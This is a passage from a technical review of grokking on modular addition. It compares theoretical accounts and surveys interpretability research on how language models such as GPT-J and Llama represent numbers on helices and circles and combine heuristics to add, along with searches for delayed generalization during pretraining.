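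A more direct test transformed the inputs with random circulant matrices. An ordinary kernel machine given these features generalized better than the machine that had to learn its own. Neural networks trained on 17.5 percent of the table also did better with the transformed inputs, reaching 100 percent held-out accuracy within several hundred passes through the data. Networks with ordinary inputs hadn't done so after 3,000.

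Delayed generalization on this task therefore doesn't require a neural network, gradient descent, weight decay or a falling training loss, though the last three may still affect the delay in networks. The kernel machine's delay also differs in kind from a network's, because the kernel machine solves for a new predictor in every round, whereas a network changes all its weights in small steps.

A learner can generalize with a random circulant matrix, which normally contains every frequency, so it doesn't need to reduce the frequencies to a few. Many networks seem to have few circles because of how they train, not because of the task.

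### Comparison with the 2022 effective theory

| Theory | Main assumptions | Predictions | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 effective theory | Pairs with equal answers attract; the decoder barely learns | An evenly spaced line; the data and time needed | Circles; a decoder that learns |
| Morwani and colleagues | Whole table; squaring units; best possible weights | One frequency per unit, with all frequencies in use | Training time; held-out pairs |
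| *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* | Whole table; squaring units; very small starting weights | Which frequency wins each unit | Later training; held-out pairs |
| Pracher and colleagues | Squared error; weight decay; one direction at a time | How the delay depends on training settings | Competition between frequencies |

The newer theories account for the circles but don't predict how much data a network needs, which was the 2022 theory's most useful prediction. Two of them use the whole table, where the shift symmetry is exact. A random training set breaks the symmetry, and neither theory predicts how much of this a network can tolerate. Pracher and colleagues train on part of the table, but they represent the point of generalization by a threshold that they fit to experiments. They cite Mohamadi and colleagues (2024) for a result closer to a data requirement, that networks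 which learn features can generalize from fewer examples than networks in the early kernel regime.

None of these theories derives the number of circles that survive in a network with shared embeddings. The Yale equations come closest to explaining which circles survive, but to do so fully they would have to include weight decay and an embedding layer that all the hidden units share.

The kernel experiments support the 2022 theory's central claim, that generalization comes from structure in the embeddings, in a setting the theory wasn't built for. The Recursive Feature Machine fits the training data perfectly in every round, and its held-out accuracy improves only because its features improve.

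## What carries over to language models

Small networks trained only on modular addition learn to place numbers on circles, often long after fitting their training data. Large language models pick up addition while learning to predict text. Whether they use similar circles is a separate question from whether they generalize late, because either could happen without the other.

### Numbers on a helix

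Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model all 10,000 ordinary, non-modular sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia 77.2 percent and Llama 98.0 percent.

They found that the vector for a number a inside these models is roughly a weighted combination of nine terms:

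a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first term places the number on a line, and each pair of waves places it on a circle. Moving around a circle while moving steadily along a line traces a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combination a generalized helix. The number 37 is at position 37 on the line, seven tenths of the way around the circle with period 10, and two fifths of the way around the one with period 5. The periods match the decimal system. For example, a number's position on the circle with period 10 depends only on its last digit.

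To fit the helix, the researchers reduced the vectors to 100 principal components and used linear regression to find the best weights for the nine terms. They then tested whether the model uses the helix, which a good fit alone doesn't show, with activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of a model into another. Suppose the model is given 12 + 25. The researchers replace the vector for 12 with the fitted vector for 37 and measure how much the logit of 62 rises. They compared this rise with the effect of the real vector for 37 and of other approximations with the same number of terms.

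| Vector inserted | Rise in logit, a + b | Rise in logit, a − 23 | Rise in logit, 1.5 × a |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own vector | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.85 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.84 |

These figures are for GPT-J, at whichever layer gave the largest effect. On addition, the helix recovered 86 percent of the effect of the real vector, and the principal components recovered 74 percent. Beating the principal components is a strong result, because they capture as much of the variation as any nine directions can. The helix stopped working when the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting it, so its success doesn't come just from having nine adjustable terms. On multiplication by 1.5, it did worse than the principal components, which suggests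 the vectors also contain structure the helix doesn't capture.

Circles are less natural for ordinary addition than for modular addition, since a line would be enough in principle, but Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that a line isn't precise enough. They fitted one to GPT-J's number vectors and added numbers by adding their positions along it. The line fit very closely (R² = 0.997), but for sums below 100 this method got less than 20 percent right, compared with more than 80 percent for GPT-J itself. Neighbouring numbers are far apart on a circle with period 2 or 10, so a small error in position is less likely to change the answer than it is on a line.

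### Is it the clock algorithm?

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that all three models add by the clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers. They worked out the steps in most detail for GPT-J:

1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position in the prompt.
2. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
3. MLP layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn that helix into logits.

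The helix for a + b affects the model's answer. At some layers, its nine terms restored more of the model's behaviour than 27 principal components of the vector at the last position. The researchers also replaced the inputs to the most important neurons, about 1 percent of the total, with fitted waves. These neurons then achieved about 75 percent of the performance they had with their real inputs.

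But they couldn't isolate how the MLP layers combine the two helices in the second step. They suspect that the layers use the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, which multiply the sines and cosines of a and b. That multiplication distinguishes the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, so their evidence shows that GPT-J adds on circles but not that it uses the clock algorithm. The evidence is even weaker for Llama, where the helix for a + b had less effect on the answer. They attribute this to Llama's different type of MLP layer and think the model probably uses a modified algorithm.

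GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with the helix. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 percent were too low by exactly 10 and 27.9 percent were too high by exactly 10. These answers have the same position as the correct answer on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and differ from it only on the line and the largest circle. However, any method that finds the last digit separately from the rough size of the answer would make the same mistakes.

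Periodic number vectors are weak evidence of an algorithm on their own. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They then trained an LSTM and a transformer on the same 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The LSTM's number vectors had the stronger peak at period 10, but a linear classifier did no better than guessing when it used them to predict a number's last digit. With the transformer's vectors, the classifier got 85 percent of the way from guessing to a perfect score. This objection largely does not apply to Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiments on GPT-J, because they changed the vectors and measured the effect on the model's answer.

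### The case for heuristics

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides most earlier research on arithmetic in language models into studies that find algorithms and studies that find heuristics. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues make the main case for heuristics in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They too studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, and concluded that the models rely on many simple rules that each slightly raise the logits of plausible answers.

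On the prompt 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls in a certain range. No single rule determines the answer, but enough of these neurons raise the logit of 158 to make it the highest.

Nikankin and colleagues first identified the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for arithmetic, which accounted for 96 percent of its performance on prompts that it answered correctly. They then selected the 200 most important neurons for each arithmetic operation in each of 16 layers, and matched 91 percent of these neurons to at least one type of heuristic. Accuracy on the prompts to which a heuristic applied was 95 percent, and switching off all of that heuristic's neurons lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points. The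 effect on other prompts was generally smaller.

The experiment shows that the neurons matter on the inputs their patterns predict. It is weaker evidence that the model has no algorithm, because the researchers chose the heuristic types by looking at neurons one at a time, and a neuron that reads a helix would often match one of those types. For example, a neuron that reads the helix's circle with period 2 responds to even numbers, and one that reads its line can respond to a range. The two explanations could therefore describe the same neurons.

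Anthropic's research on its Claude models points to a similar mixture. Anthropic (2025) describes a method that identifies interpretable features inside a model and traces how they interact. A review of the company's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes an addition feature that responds when the inputs end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. The feature works like an entry in a lookup table, but 100 entries cover every pair of last digits, so the table generalizes far beyond memorized sums. *Language model mysteries revealed*, a news summary of the same research, adds that Claude uses parallel paths for mental arithmetic and that the method captures only part of the model's computation.

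### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) come closest to settling this question, at least for Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as "Which month is six months after August?" This is addition modulo 12, and earlier research had found that language models arrange the months in a circle. If the toy results carried over directly, the model would find the answer by moving six steps around that circle.

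The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and later converts 14 to February. To show this, the researchers took the part of the internal vector that holds the answer to a question about months and copied it into an unrelated sum. The model then gave the ordinary sum, such as 14, in more than 60 percent of cases, and it never answered with a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. Weekdays and hours gave similar results. The model failed at explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, the task closest to that of the small networks.

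Some of the successful cases gave 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit in these questions because the sums are always small. All the circles they found have periods that divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall at the same point on each circle.

Most of the addition takes place in the MLP at layer 18, mainly in 28 of its neurons, about 0.2 percent of the layer. Switching off these neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86 percent. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum modulo its own period. Goodfire, the company behind the research, gives the example of 6 + 8, which is 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10.

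Individually, these neurons look like heuristics. One neuron's output is the product of two factors. For questions about hours, one factor responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. But the neurons with period 5 jointly produce a vector that points to the correct sum modulo 5. As a group, they carry out something close to an algorithm, which is hard to see from single neurons. This procedure resembles the general one that McCracken and colleagues proposed for small networks, in which each of several circles narrows down the answer.

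The two factors may also supply the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find. Each neuron in Llama's MLP layers multiplies two factors computed from the layer's input. On the calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one factor that depends on the starting point and another that depends on the number of steps. On ordinary addition, though, both factors depend on both numbers in all 28 neurons, so the match with the clock's formulas is less clear. GPT-J's MLP layers have no such multiplication built in, so this can't explain how GPT-J adds.

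Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not work out how it converts 14 to February. Heuristics could also matter more on other tasks. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that a combination of heuristics explained models' comparisons of quantities better than the alternatives it tested, but notes that exact computation may coexist with heuristics in the same model.

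### Looking for a delay in pretraining

In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu and colleagues reported seeing no clear grokking in large language models. They had thought it possible because language tasks depend heavily on good word embeddings. They suggested that it might be absent because the best representation of language is much messier than a line or a circle, or because a pretrained model doesn't have to learn its representations from scratch. The second reason could explain the absence of grokking only in fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, and not in pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text.

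Pretraining usually goes through its text about once, so each batch effectively tests the model on unseen examples. The training loss therefore can't fall long before the loss on similar unseen text. A grokking-like delay can appear only for material that recurs in the text, or between learning to predict text and learning to do some other task. Researchers have looked for both kinds of delay.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) compared text prediction with other tasks in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights. They used ten evenly spaced checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and 10,000 training samples in each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. They counted a sample as memorized once its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions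 and tested it on standard benchmarks.

They found no point at which the whole model grokked. They then grouped training samples by when the model memorized them, grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly, and matched training groups with test groups that had similar text. In the four matched groups they show for mathematics, test accuracy jumped after the training loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for samples memorized later. They call this local grokking.

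This is weak evidence of grokking. Sorting questions by when the model starts to answer them consistently makes a jump in each group almost inevitable. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may have a low loss on a sample it hasn't yet seen. That low loss would itself be a form of generalization.

Their measurements of routing inside the model are more interesting. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, so it sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. After the loss on a group of samples levelled off, the routes for different samples became more alike. The average difference between routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98, depending on the area. But these correlations come from at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated.

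In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues criticize that study because its fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the effects come from pretraining, and because it has no held-out set to compare with the training loss. They studied recurring material instead, training models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights for 2,000 steps and testing them on pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The researchers split the pairs by whether the key phrase, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference", appeared word for word in the training text.

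The models reached 80 percent accuracy on the exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps earlier than on the unexposed ones, depending on the grammatical rule and the random start. To check that the delay wasn't due to chance in how the pairs were split, Muckatira and colleagues compared each delay with those from 1,000 random splits of the same sizes. Five of the six sets of sentences that met their criteria had a significant delay in at least two runs. The sixth had none, and the researchers left it out of the main analysis.

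The delay is real but hard to interpret, because phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model learns sooner, and random splits don't control for that. Both accuracy curves also rise during early training, without the long flat stretch typical of grokking. Li and colleagues mention an earlier report by Lv and colleagues of grokking-like behaviour in a 162-million-weight model as it learned to copy text during pretraining on 40 billion tokens.

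Arithmetic ability seems to develop gradually. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 training steps and found that its heuristics accumulated steadily, with no sign that they replaced an earlier mechanism. But they started at step 23,000, when the model could already do arithmetic well, so they would have missed any earlier transition. Fu and colleagues tracked the periodic structure of number vectors throughout pretraining and also found a smooth increase.

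### Which differences matter

**Repeated passes over a small dataset.** The evidence is strongest for dataset size. On arithmetic, more data shortens or removes the delay before generalization, and Liu and colleagues needed small training sets to produce a delay on other tasks. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that as the modulus p grows, fewer model sizes grok consistently. For p = 193, 197 and 199, no model size tested showed a delay in every one of its ten runs.

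Model size alone doesn't prevent grokking. Fu and colleagues trained a 300-million-weight transformer on about 500,000 sums for roughly 1,000 passes, with each number as a single token. With the AdamW optimizer, it grokked from one random start and never generalized from another. When the same design learned sums of up to nine digits, with new examples drawn throughout training, it developed consistent periodic structure. That comparison can't isolate the effect of repeating examples, because the longer numbers also took up several tokens each. The model had to add each three-digit block modulo 1,000, which itself encourages circular representations.

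**A single exact rule** doesn't guarantee grokking, as the failed run on three-digit sums shows. It isn't strictly necessary either, since Liu and colleagues induced delays on images and film reviews. Such a rule probably makes a delay easier to see, because an average over many skills could hide separate delays. In the models of Muckatira and colleagues, the overall training loss fell smoothly while different grammatical skills improved at different times. Partial rules may also help make progress gradual. A heuristic that gets the rough size of a sum right improves a language model's predictions immediately, but knowing the rough size of a + b is much less useful in modular addition. Nobody seems to have tested this by varying how much a partial rule helps while keeping the amount of data fixed.

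**A known best representation.** Training depends on whether the network starts with a suitable representation, not on whether researchers know the best one. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, circular encodings removed the delay before generalization on modular addition, but a language model's embeddings did not. This may be because pretraining prepares a model for decimal arithmetic but not for an arbitrary modulus. In the pretrained models that Fu and colleagues measured, a linear classifier could read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10, but was near chance for 3, 7 and 9.

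A model pretrained on normal text learned six- and nine-digit decimal addition much faster in fine-tuning than one pretrained on text whose numbers had been randomly replaced. This supports Liu and colleagues' suggestion that pretraining reduces grokking if the new task suits the representations the model already has.

Their other suggestion, that language needs messier representations, has only indirect support. Muckatira and colleagues compared their models' internal vectors for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and calculated an effective number of dimensions for the differences. This number generally rose, whereas the similar measure for the transformer on addition modulo 53 dropped when the model generalized.
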